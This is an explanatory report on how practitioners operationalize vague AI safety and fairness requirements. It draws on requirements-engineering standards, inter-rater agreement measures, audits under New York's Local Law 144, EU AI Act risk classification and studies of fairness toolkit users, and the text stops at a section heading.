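# Can Engineers Apply Vague Safety Requirements? What Studies of Practitioners Show

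## What a safety requirement leaves engineers to decide

A safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule about what developers must build, test or hold back so that a system does not cause harm. One example is "Do not deploy a model with dangerous cyber capability unless adequate safeguards are in place." Legislators, standards bodies and the companies that train the most capable models write such rules, and many of the rules depend on words like "fair", "adequate" or "high risk". Practitioners, the people whose job is to build, test, audit or manage AI or software systems, have to operationalize the rules, which means turning them into definite tasks, measurements and pass-or-fail conditions.

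Nobody can do that with the cyber sentence just by reading it more carefully. Before a team can obey it, someone has to settle at least these questions:

- Does the rule apply at all? A company might release a model to fifty selected customers, let only its own staff use it, or lightly retrain a model that is already on sale. Any of these may or may not be a case of "deploying a model".
- What do the terms mean? "Dangerous cyber capability" could be the ability to find unknown flaws in software, to write code that exploits them, or to carry out a whole break-in without help. It could also depend on the user, since a model that barely helps an expert may turn a novice into a competent attacker.
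- What should the team measure? It could count the hacking puzzles the model solves, or its break-ins to a simulated company network, or the hours it saves a human tester. Each of these is a proxy, a quantity that engineers measure in place of the one the rule is about.
- Where is the threshold, the value at which the rule starts to bind or counts as broken? One break-in per hundred attempts, or fifty? The safeguards need a line of their own, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter may let through.
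- What evidence counts? The team may have results from its own testers or from outsiders, from one run or from hundreds, from the final model or from a version three months older.
- Who decides? The engineers who built the model, a separate safety group, the chief executive and an outside auditor could all claim the last word, and they may not agree.

Teams that usually agree on each of these six questions can still easily disagree on at least one. Suppose two competent teams work separately and have a 90% chance of making the same choice on each question. If the choices are independent, the chance of matching on all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Real choices are not independent, and two teams can measure different things and still reach the same verdict, so this figure only illustrates the risk. Finding out how far real teams diverge requires observing them.

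### Vague, ambiguous and underspecified wording

"Adequate" is vague because it has borderline cases. A filter that stops no hacking requests is plainly inadequate, but the word's definition doesn't settle whether a filter that stops 97% of them is adequate. Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, give an older example, a sensor that must work with "sufficient accuracy". Nobody can test the sensor against that requirement until someone specifies how accurate it must be. They also warn that loopholes such as "as far as possible" can have severe consequences late in a project, when the customer has to accept or reject the finished product.

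Ambiguous wording has two or more readings, each of which may be precise. Kuehl and Hawker, in lecture notes for a software engineering course at the Rochester Institute of Technology, use the sentence "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", where "they" could be the roads or the trucks. Readers can resolve that one with common sense. Common sense is less help with "Test all models and agents with internet access", where the last three words may restrict only the agents or the models as well, and the two readings lead to different test plans. In *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry finds the same mistakes in software specifications as in legal contracts, including a misplaced "only" and unclear grouping of "and" and "or". A reader who sees one meaning has no reason to look for another, and Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) point out that customers and developers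 can disagree about what a requirement means without knowing it.

A requirement can also be underspecified, meaning that every word is clear but it omits something engineers must know before they can carry it out. For example, "Test the model's hacking ability before release" omits who does the testing, with what tools and for how long. IEEE 830 (IEEE, 1998), an engineering association's guide to writing software requirements, contrasts "a typist can do function X" with a version that gives the typist's grade, the minutes allowed and an hour of training beforehand. IEEE also advises writers to mark any gap they cannot yet fill as "to be determined" and to state why the answer is missing, what must happen to supply it, who is responsible and by when.

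Writers on requirements often use "ambiguity" to cover vagueness too; Kuehl and Hawker, for example, classify "adequate" and "sufficient" as ambiguous. But the two problems need different fixes. An editor can fix an ambiguous sentence by moving a phrase, while a vague one needs someone with the authority to set a limit and perhaps defend it.

Software can find some of these faults. Femmer and colleagues built a tool that searches for eight of them, including superlatives, unclear pronouns and loopholes, and tried it on documents from three companies and from university students. On average it caught 82% of the faults, and 59% of its warnings were right. Human readers are a less reliable benchmark than one might expect. In an earlier study that Femmer and colleagues describe, Gleich and colleagues asked people to highlight the ambiguities in a set of requirements and compared their answers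 with a tool's warnings. Only 34% of the warnings matched what the people had marked, while 97% matched an answer key that the researchers built mostly from written guidelines. So readers passed over many phrases that violated the guidelines, either because they understood the phrases or because they mistakenly thought they did.

### What makes a requirement testable

In requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out and writing down what a system must do, a long-standing criterion for a usable requirement is that someone can check whether it has been met. IEEE called a requirement "verifiable" if there is "some finite cost-effective process" by which a person or machine can check that the product meets it. Its examples of unverifiable requirements were "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen". Its example of a verifiable one was that a program must produce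 its output within 20 seconds of a given event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds 100% of the time. IEEE advised removing or revising any requirement that nobody could devise a way to check.

Precise words are not enough to pass this criterion. IEEE also rejected "the program shall never enter an infinite loop", which contains no vague words, because testing for it is theoretically impossible. IEEE's own good example has a similar problem. No finite number of trials can confirm "100% of the time", and a tester would still have to choose how many trials to run and how busy the machine should be. Safety rules often have this problem too. A team can show that a model broke into a network, but a thousand failed attempts do not prove that a better-equipped attacker using the model would also fail.

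The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 replaced the guide in 2011. The 2018 edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. It defines a condition as a measurable attribute that indicates when the requirement applies. "A model with dangerous cyber capability" does not yet meet that definition of a condition because it includes no way to measure the danger.

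The standard lists nine characteristics of a good requirement. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that checks requirements against all nine, summarizes "verifiable" as meaning that a requirement can be confirmed by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test. "Correct" is a separate characteristic. It means that the requirement accurately represents the need behind it, which a reader cannot judge from the wording alone. For example, engineers could easily check a rule that forbids the release of any model that breaks into a certain test network in more than 5 of 100 attempts, but the rule would still be wrong if the test network looked nothing like the networks attackers target.

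The standard mostly leaves its users to decide how to make a requirement verifiable. *UOOR* (2025), a paper on a method for writing requirements, finds little guidance in the standard beyond the remark that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable". Inthongsuk and colleagues cite a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% were unfamiliar with the standard. In their own study of ten practitioners, mainly from small and medium-sized firms in Thailand, all ten reported problems with ambiguous requirements, and none used a formal checklist, standard or tool to review them.

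The IEEE criterion requires a process for checking a requirement, but it does not require that two people who carry out the process get the same answer. For a safety rule that many companies or auditors must apply, it is more useful to call a requirement testable only if a stated, affordable procedure lets different competent people reach the same verdict. Researchers can check whether a requirement meets this stricter definition by giving several people the requirement and the same cases, then counting how often their verdicts agree.

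### Measuring agreement between reviewers

The counting needs some care. Suppose two reviewers each judge whether the same 100 AI systems have adequate safeguards, with these results:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| Reviewer A fails | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same case the same verdict. The simplest measure of it is the percentage of matching verdicts. The reviewers match on 85 passes and 3 failures, so their agreement is 88%, which seems high.

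But both of them pass nearly everything. Two people who each passed 91% of the systems at random, without looking at any of them, would both pass a given system with probability 0.91 × 0.91, or 0.828. They would both fail it with probability 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.008. Luck alone would therefore give them about 84% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which *Beyond kappa* sets out for the case of two raters, corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the reviewers achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

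kappa = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The table shows fifteen systems that at least one reviewer failed, and the reviewers agreed on only three of them, which is consistent with the low score. The outcome for the other twelve would depend on who reviewed them.

Kappa can change, however, even when the number of disputes stays the same. If the reviewers again split on twelve systems, six each way, but agreed on 44 passes and 44 failures, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes this as the kappa paradox, in which high chance agreement can make kappa low even though the reviewers nearly always match. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports a deeper objection,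 that the formula unrealistically assumes that people always guess. Two experts may both pass most systems because most systems really are fine, but kappa discounts the resulting agreement as chance.

The objection applies particularly to safety reviews if serious failures are rare. A kappa of 0.27 is a reason to examine the disputed cases, and readers learn more from the whole table than from either number alone. Agreement also differs from accuracy, since two reviewers who share the same misreading will agree perfectly.

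### What studies of practitioners can establish

Most research on how practitioners handle such rules relies instead on asking them. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI" work, a label that covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only studies that gathered data from people in industry, through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods. They excluded papers that only proposed a tool and studies that covered only academics or public-sector developers. The search ended in August 2025, and the oldest papers they found date from 2019.

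Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Twenty-eight used surveys, and 26 used workshops, typically with about a dozen people. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Some papers combined methods.

These methods suit different questions. Researchers can use interviews to learn what practitioners believe a rule means, what they remember doing about it and what got in their way. Interviews are poor evidence of how often any of this happens, and people may misremember events or make them sound neater than they were. A survey can estimate how common an opinion is if the sample is representative. In a think-aloud session, a practitioner voices each thought while working through a task, so the researcher can see mistakes that the practitioner is unaware of and would never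 report in an interview. However, these sessions involve few participants and usually an artificial task.

Only an experiment can isolate the effect of the wording. The researcher randomly assigns people to receive either a vague or a precise version of a rule, then compares what the two groups produce. But the exercise is usually short, and participants work without pressure from a launch date or a manager. Analyses of published documents, such as companies' audit reports or safety policies, examine real decisions with real consequences. However, the researcher sees only what the companies chose to publish and can rarely tell how they reached those decisions.

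The research that Deng and colleagues reviewed has gaps that bear directly on the cyber sentence. Most of the studies concern predictive models rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues name the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as places for future researchers to study. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues were also reviewing their own field, since all nine have published papers that met the review's criteria and five work at Microsoft Research.

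Its finding on wording is still hard to dismiss, because more than 100 of the 161 papers report that the available guidance, policies and tools are too abstract to apply to development work. The complaint appears in the earliest studies and persists in those from 2025, even though practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI by then, and fairness toolkits (software that computes measures of group differences in a model's outputs) had come into wider use. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, whose organizations struggled to apply the guidelines of large technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Practitioners in several other recent studies had the same difficulty with their own employers' policies. But more than 120 of the papers also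 report that companies give this work too little priority, which could also explain why practitioners struggle.

Nearly all of this evidence is testimony. *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view*, an earlier review by Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024), drew on 38 studies and sorted their findings into practitioners' awareness, perceptions, needs, challenges and approaches. These categories give a fair idea of what researchers in this area usually collect. Testimony that a policy is too abstract does not show how much its readers differ in applying it. An engineer who complains may still build the same thing as everyone else, and a count of complaints would miss an engineer who finds the policy clear but reads it differently from a colleague. To measure divergence, researchers have to give several competent people the same text and the same case, then compare their responses.

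## Deciding whether a rule applies: New York's hiring audits and the EU AI Act

New York City created something close to such a comparison in July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Every employer in the city worked from the same text, and those that thought the law covered them had to publish an audit. This was a natural experiment at best, since employers used different tools on different applicants and their audits could differ even if they all read the law the same way. Still, researchers could examine what many organizations did with one rule instead of asking them about it.

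### A fixed formula with no pass mark

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, sets out the basic duty in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may not use one of these tools unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received certain notices. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

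The city also specified the calculation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool selected. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the sample's median.

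Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for employment discrimination cases, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice screens out one group disproportionately. In the example, one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.78. A 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of the legal theory behind the rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that the order's effect on federal policy is still unclear.

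Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. In most of the interviews, auditors called the federal figure of 0.8 a flawed target that they had to address anyway because their clients needed it.

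### Employers judge whether the law covers them

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the definition DCWP later adopted in its rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from another source, such as a recruiter's judgment.

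This definition is more precise than the phrase it explains, but it depends on how the employer uses the software. Suppose two employers buy the same program to score applicants. One gives the score 50% of the weight and an interview 30%, so the law applies. The other reverses those weights and never lets the score overrule anything, so the law doesn't apply. An outsider would see the same program at both companies, and an employer could stop being covered by the law by changing a percentage in its hiring policy.

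Groves and colleagues report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. This finding comes from interviews, not a count of companies, but a search for published audits gave consistent results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

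Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. They did not accuse these employers of breaking the law, and they list seven possible explanations. The employer may use no such tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted its documents where the students did not find them. Or it may have completed an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky.

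That last explanation is plausible because the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. So the low count does not show that employers found the text confusing, since some may have understood it well and stayed silent. Employers with worse figures had the same incentive to withhold them, which may have affected the published results. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright's team collected were above 0.8.

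### One formula, different data

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations and produced by at least 11 auditing firms. All of these organizations had decided to publish, so their audits show how much discretion the formula leaves once the question of scope is settled.

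Auditors differed first in the data they used. The rules call for historical data from real applicants but allow "test data" if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the source for the remaining 9%. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores would give every group a ratio near 1 in a large enough sample, even if the tool's scores for real applicants differed widely by group.

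An auditor using historical data may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even for different jobs, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted about tools from the vendor HireVue, and concluded that the reports probably drew on the same analyses. Employers also set different cut-off scores for advancing a candidate, so a pooled ratio may not describe what happens at any one employer.

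If every group's rate is divided by the highest rate, no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to auditors interpreting differently which groups to consider when choosing the comparator. That choice can determine whether a ratio falls below the four-fifths line (0.8). Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.72 if their rate is divided by the men's rate, but 0.84 if it is divided by the rate for all 200 applicants, which is 0.43.

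The most common problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and several audits lacked these details for far more applicants than they had them for. The law tells auditors to leave such people out of the ratios and report how many there were. To see what that can hide, take the original example and add 40 applicants of unrecorded sex, none of whom the tool selected:

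| Who the 40 applicants were | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 40 of 140 | 0.57 |
| Half women, half men | 50 of 120 | 40 of 120 | 0.80 |
| All men | 50 of 140 | 40 of 100 | 1.12 |

The published figure would be 0.80 in every case. Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each group by assuming that all of the missing applicants, *x* in number, belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

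selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

The selection rate for women in the example could be anywhere from 40/140 to 80/140, which gives an impact ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits, the lower end of the range fell below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both assumptions are guesses, and the gap between the two results gives some idea of how uncertain the published ratios are.

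### One job or all jobs together

An auditor also has to decide whether to calculate a ratio for each job or one ratio for all of them. Bommasani and colleagues studied this choice with data from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90, which looked acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues then analyzed each position separately and counted those where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. By this measure, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Pooling hid this because differences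 at one position can cancel out differences at another. In an extreme case, a vendor could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still report equal rates overall.

The 10.6% figure reflects a statistical correction, which Bommasani and colleagues applied because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large differences by chance. Without it the figure is 17.6%, and they note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to an enforcement agency deciding which employers to investigate. Their data ends in December 2022, before New York began enforcement, and comes from applicants in many countries, so it does not show what any particular Local Law 144 audit concealed. It still shows that two auditors could take the same records, calculate every ratio correctly and report opposite findings. Under federal guidelines, discrimination is assessed job by job, but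 according to Bommasani and colleagues the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and per-job ratios.

Because the city fixed the formula, people disagree instead about decisions made before the calculation: whether to audit at all, whose data to use, and which applicants to group together. Better drafting could settle some of these. The city could require a ratio for each job, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and make auditors publish the range of ratios possible given the missing data. Whether the law applies is harder to settle, because that depends on an employer's internal decisions, which outsiders can't see.

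### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

Government officials also reached different results from the same documents. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported on DCWP's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

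These figures count issues, and one company can have several. If each of the 17 issues was at a different company, and one of them was the agency's own finding, the two reviews agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, would then be about 0.06. But the gap probably reflects unequal effort as well as different readings. The Comptroller found that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about potential violations. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency did not consistently seek technical help even when deciding whether a tool was covered by the law.

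DCWP rarely received complaints that could have exposed these problems, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025, and in August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation was still warning employers that little visible enforcement did not mean low risk. Enforcement may be increasing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under a new commissioner, with algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

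Legislators elsewhere have borrowed from New York's approach, but not always its precise formula for bias audits. The Washington Legal Foundation describes a Connecticut law that covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, which is still a vague test of scope. The law requires notices to applicants but no bias audit, and its hiring provisions take effect in October 2027.

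### Which systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act

Deciding whether a rule applies has larger consequences for companies in Europe. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as "high-risk". The two main kinds of high-risk system are those with a use that the Act lists, such as hiring, and those that are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws already require an outside body to assess.

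While the Act was still a draft, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, worked with partner companies to turn the Act's rules into a series of questions. It then applied the questions to 106 business uses of AI from a public library and reported the results in *AI Act* (2023). It classed 19 uses as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but could not clearly classify the other 42, or about 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

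The uncertainty varied by department. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk, since the draft named employment as a high-risk area. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Some doubts came from ambiguity, such as whether "critical infrastructure" meant the national or the European definition. Others came from vagueness in the term "safety component". Software that predicts when a machine will fail often runs outside the machine, and appliedAI could not tell whether such software counts as a safety component, or whether a system stops being one if a backup would prevent harm when it fails.

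The 40% is the share of cases that one group found unclear, not a rate of disagreement. appliedAI left open whether different people would agree with each other. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* also notes that some cases were unclear because the descriptions of the systems lacked detail, which no change to the law would fix. There was still a sign of real divergence, because appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, while its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk.

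The final text added an exception in Article 6(3). A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does not materially influence a decision. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so many hiring tools probably remain high-risk. For other systems, companies must now make a judgment much like the one New York employers make about "substantially assist". The 2023 figures predate this exception, so they can't be applied to the Act as adopted.

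Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested the final text with 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They built an online tool that led users through the classification one question at a time, with definitions and examples, and had two legal experts check its logic. They watched 11 practitioners use it on systems from their own work, then collected usage records and questionnaires from another 67 who worked alone.

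The practitioners in the observed sessions often struggled to decide whether they had an "AI system". "Safety component" was also difficult, partly because the Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery regulation, so someone who knows the older definition can misclassify a system without noticing. Several people misread the questions about prohibited uses, considering how someone might misuse their system when the questions were about its intended purpose. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the one about other EU product laws. To answer it, a practitioner may need to know which of 20 laws apply to a product and when each requires an outside assessment.

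These results show where people get stuck, but the observed sessions can't show how often two people would classify the same system differently, because each of the 11 participants brought a different system. Half of those who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident using the tool without help, but confident users can still disagree about how to classify a system.

The Commission has since tried to clarify the wording. In February 2025, after Schnitzer and colleagues had collected their data, it published guidelines on the definition of an AI system. These confirm that machine learning counts but exclude certain systems with "limited capacity" to analyze patterns and adjust their output. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the guidelines do not define that phrase. In 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines on the high-risk class and invited comments until June 23. Wilson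 Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) describes them as general principles with a non-exhaustive list of examples from various sectors. The 67 practitioners opened examples and definitions more often than other kinds of help.

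## Choosing a definition and a metric: studies of fairness toolkits

Once a team accepts that a rule applies to its system, it has to decide what the rule's words mean and what to measure. New York City made many of those decisions in advance by telling auditors to calculate impact ratios. A team told only that "The system shall be fair" has to choose a formula itself, and often looks for one in a fairness toolkit such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360).

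### What the software computes and what the user decides

To check a hiring model with either toolkit, a practitioner supplies a table of past applicants. The table lists each person's group, the model's decision and the right answer, such as whether the person was qualified. Within seconds, the toolkit returns a rate for each group, such as the share of applicants the model selected, and the gap between groups. These results depend on several choices that the user has to make.

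One choice is which groups to compare. Suppose the model selects 40 of the 50 qualified applicants in one racial group, a rate of 0.80. If those 50 people are half men and half women, and the model selects 24 of the men and 16 of the women, the rates are 0.96 for men and 0.64 for women. A user who enters only race will not see the difference between men and women.

The user also has to choose a metric, and AIF360 offers more than 70, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025). The user must then set a threshold for an acceptable gap and decide whether to subtract the two groups' rates or divide them. Rates of 10% and 2.5% are only 7.5 percentage points apart, which passes a limit of 10 points, but one is four times the other, which fails almost any limit on the ratio.

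If the gap is too large, the user can choose among methods for reducing it. Mim sorts these by when they take effect. Some adjust the data before training, some alter the training itself, and others change the model's decisions afterwards. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) points out that some methods set a different cut-off score for each group, which can itself amount to direct discrimination.

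*AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced IBM's fairness toolkit, describes fairness as a "multifaceted, context-dependent social construct that defies simple definition". It adds that the toolkit's metrics concern who receives which benefits and do not cover every meaning of fairness.

### One model, two passes and two failures

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 50 people are qualified, and the model selects 45 people, 40 of them qualified. In group B, 20 people are qualified, and the model selects 18 people, 16 of them qualified. Four common metrics give these results:

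| Metric | What it measures | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants selected | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 | Yes |
| Precision | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 40/45 = 0.89 | 16/18 = 0.89 | Yes |
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants selected | 45/100 = 0.45 | 18/100 = 0.18 | No |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 5/50 = 0.10 | 2/80 = 0.025 | No |

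An engineer who compares true positive rates or precision will report that the system is fair, while a colleague who compares selection rates will report that it is unfair, because the ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Neither has made a mistake, and the requirement gives no reason to prefer any one metric.

It is tempting to blame the model, but no model could make all four metrics match and still select anyone. The cause is the base rate, the share of each group that is qualified, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Call the base rate *p*, the true positive rate *t* and the precision *v*. The qualified people whom the model selects make up *t* × *p* of the group, and they are a share *v* of everyone it selects. It follows that:

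selection rate = *t* × *p* / *v*

false positive rate = *t* × *p* × (1 − *v*) / (*v* × (1 − *p*))

Both groups have the same *t* and *v*, so the selection rate is 0.9 × *p*, which gives 0.45 and 0.18. If two groups have different base rates but the same true positive rate and precision, their selection rates must differ. Their false positive rates must also differ, unless the model never selects an unqualified person. Even a perfect model, which selected all 70 qualified people and nobody else, would have selection rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

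The employer can make the selection rates match, but only by selecting more unqualified people or rejecting more qualified ones. Selecting 45 people from group B would mean taking at least 25 who are unqualified, so precision there could be no higher than 0.44. Selecting only 18 people from group A would mean rejecting at least 32 of its 50 qualified applicants. The employer could match the false positive rates by selecting six more unqualified people from group B, but this would lower that group's precision to 0.67 and help no qualified applicants.

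These figures assume that the employer's records correctly show who was qualified. If past managers underrated people from group B, the recorded base rate of 0.2 is wrong, and so are the metrics that depend on it. If ten of the rejected applicants in group B could have done the job but the employer recorded them as unqualified, the true positive rate for that group would be 16/30, or 0.53, while the toolkit would still report 0.80.

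### How practitioners used toolkits up to 2023

Researchers began to study toolkit users around 2021, when few practitioners had tried the software. In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee (2021) presented research she did with Jatinder Singh. They ran a focus group, compared six toolkits, and then conducted interviews and an anonymous survey of data scientists and machine learning practitioners. They found several gaps between what the toolkits could do and what practitioners needed. These included a steep learning curve and limited guidance on choosing a metric, according to Thirunahari's slides on the paper, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*. Practitioners also complained of too much information and of oversimplified results.

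Richardson and colleagues, in *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), gave 20 practitioners a simulated scenario in which they used fairness toolkits to make critical decisions, then surveyed and interviewed them. The toolkits strongly influenced the participants' decisions, although the participants found much to improve in how the software presented its results. This is worrying because a user who relies on a number without understanding it has in effect let the toolkit's designers choose the definition of fairness.

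In a study published in 2022, Deng and another group of co-authors had practitioners think aloud while learning about and using fairness toolkits. They also ran an anonymous online survey to see how widely the findings held. Deng and colleagues recount in their 2026 review that some participants who regarded sex as a sensitive attribute tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring that column.

Deleting the column stops the model from using sex directly, but other columns can carry much of the same information. A gap in employment or the name of a women's college may still let the model treat men and women differently. Deletion can also hide the problem from the team, because nobody can calculate a rate for women without knowing which applicants are women.

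Balayn and colleagues came closest to giving many people the same case. Between April and June 2022 they interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360 and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. Every participant received a dataset and a brief from an imaginary hospital that wanted to optimize its costs and services. They had to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would return within 30 days. The ten participants without that experience then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

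The tutorial helped the newcomers consider fairness. It did not naturally occur to them on the hospital task, but on the later task they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair and weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, though sometimes superficially. Participants who already knew a toolkit said it saved them time and gave them a way to discuss fairness with colleagues who couldn't code.

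But 12 of the 30 participants ran every metric in the toolkit without considering what each one meant, then accepted a model once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. They included six of the ten newcomers to fairness work, four of the nine participants with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. In the hiring example, a team that works this way would find two metrics that pass after running only four.

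Deng and colleagues interpret this behavior more harshly than Balayn and colleagues did in the original paper. They write that many practitioners tried "to falsely justify" a model's fairness with the metrics they picked. Balayn and colleagues report arbitrary choices and a lack of reflection, which could come from haste or ignorance as easily as from a wish to make the model pass. Agathe Balayn is an author of both papers, so the difference is probably in the wording. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because better explanations can help a confused engineer but will not stop one who is looking for a metric that makes the model look fair.

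The choice of toolkit made no notable difference to how participants thought about harm. How they had learned about fairness seemed to matter more. All seven participants who had been in contact with researchers, and all three who had worked in interdisciplinary teams, judged metrics by the use case. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. Courses did not reliably help. Four people whose ethics courses had included toolkits did not mention any harm during the interview.

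These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign people to them, so the type of training may not have caused the difference. For example, people who like to question their tools may also seek out researchers. The sample probably makes practitioners look better than they are, because the participants were unpaid volunteers who typically wanted to learn about algorithmic harm. Balayn and colleagues designed the study to explain why practices differ rather than to count how often two people reach the same verdict.

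### Wider use and the same confusions

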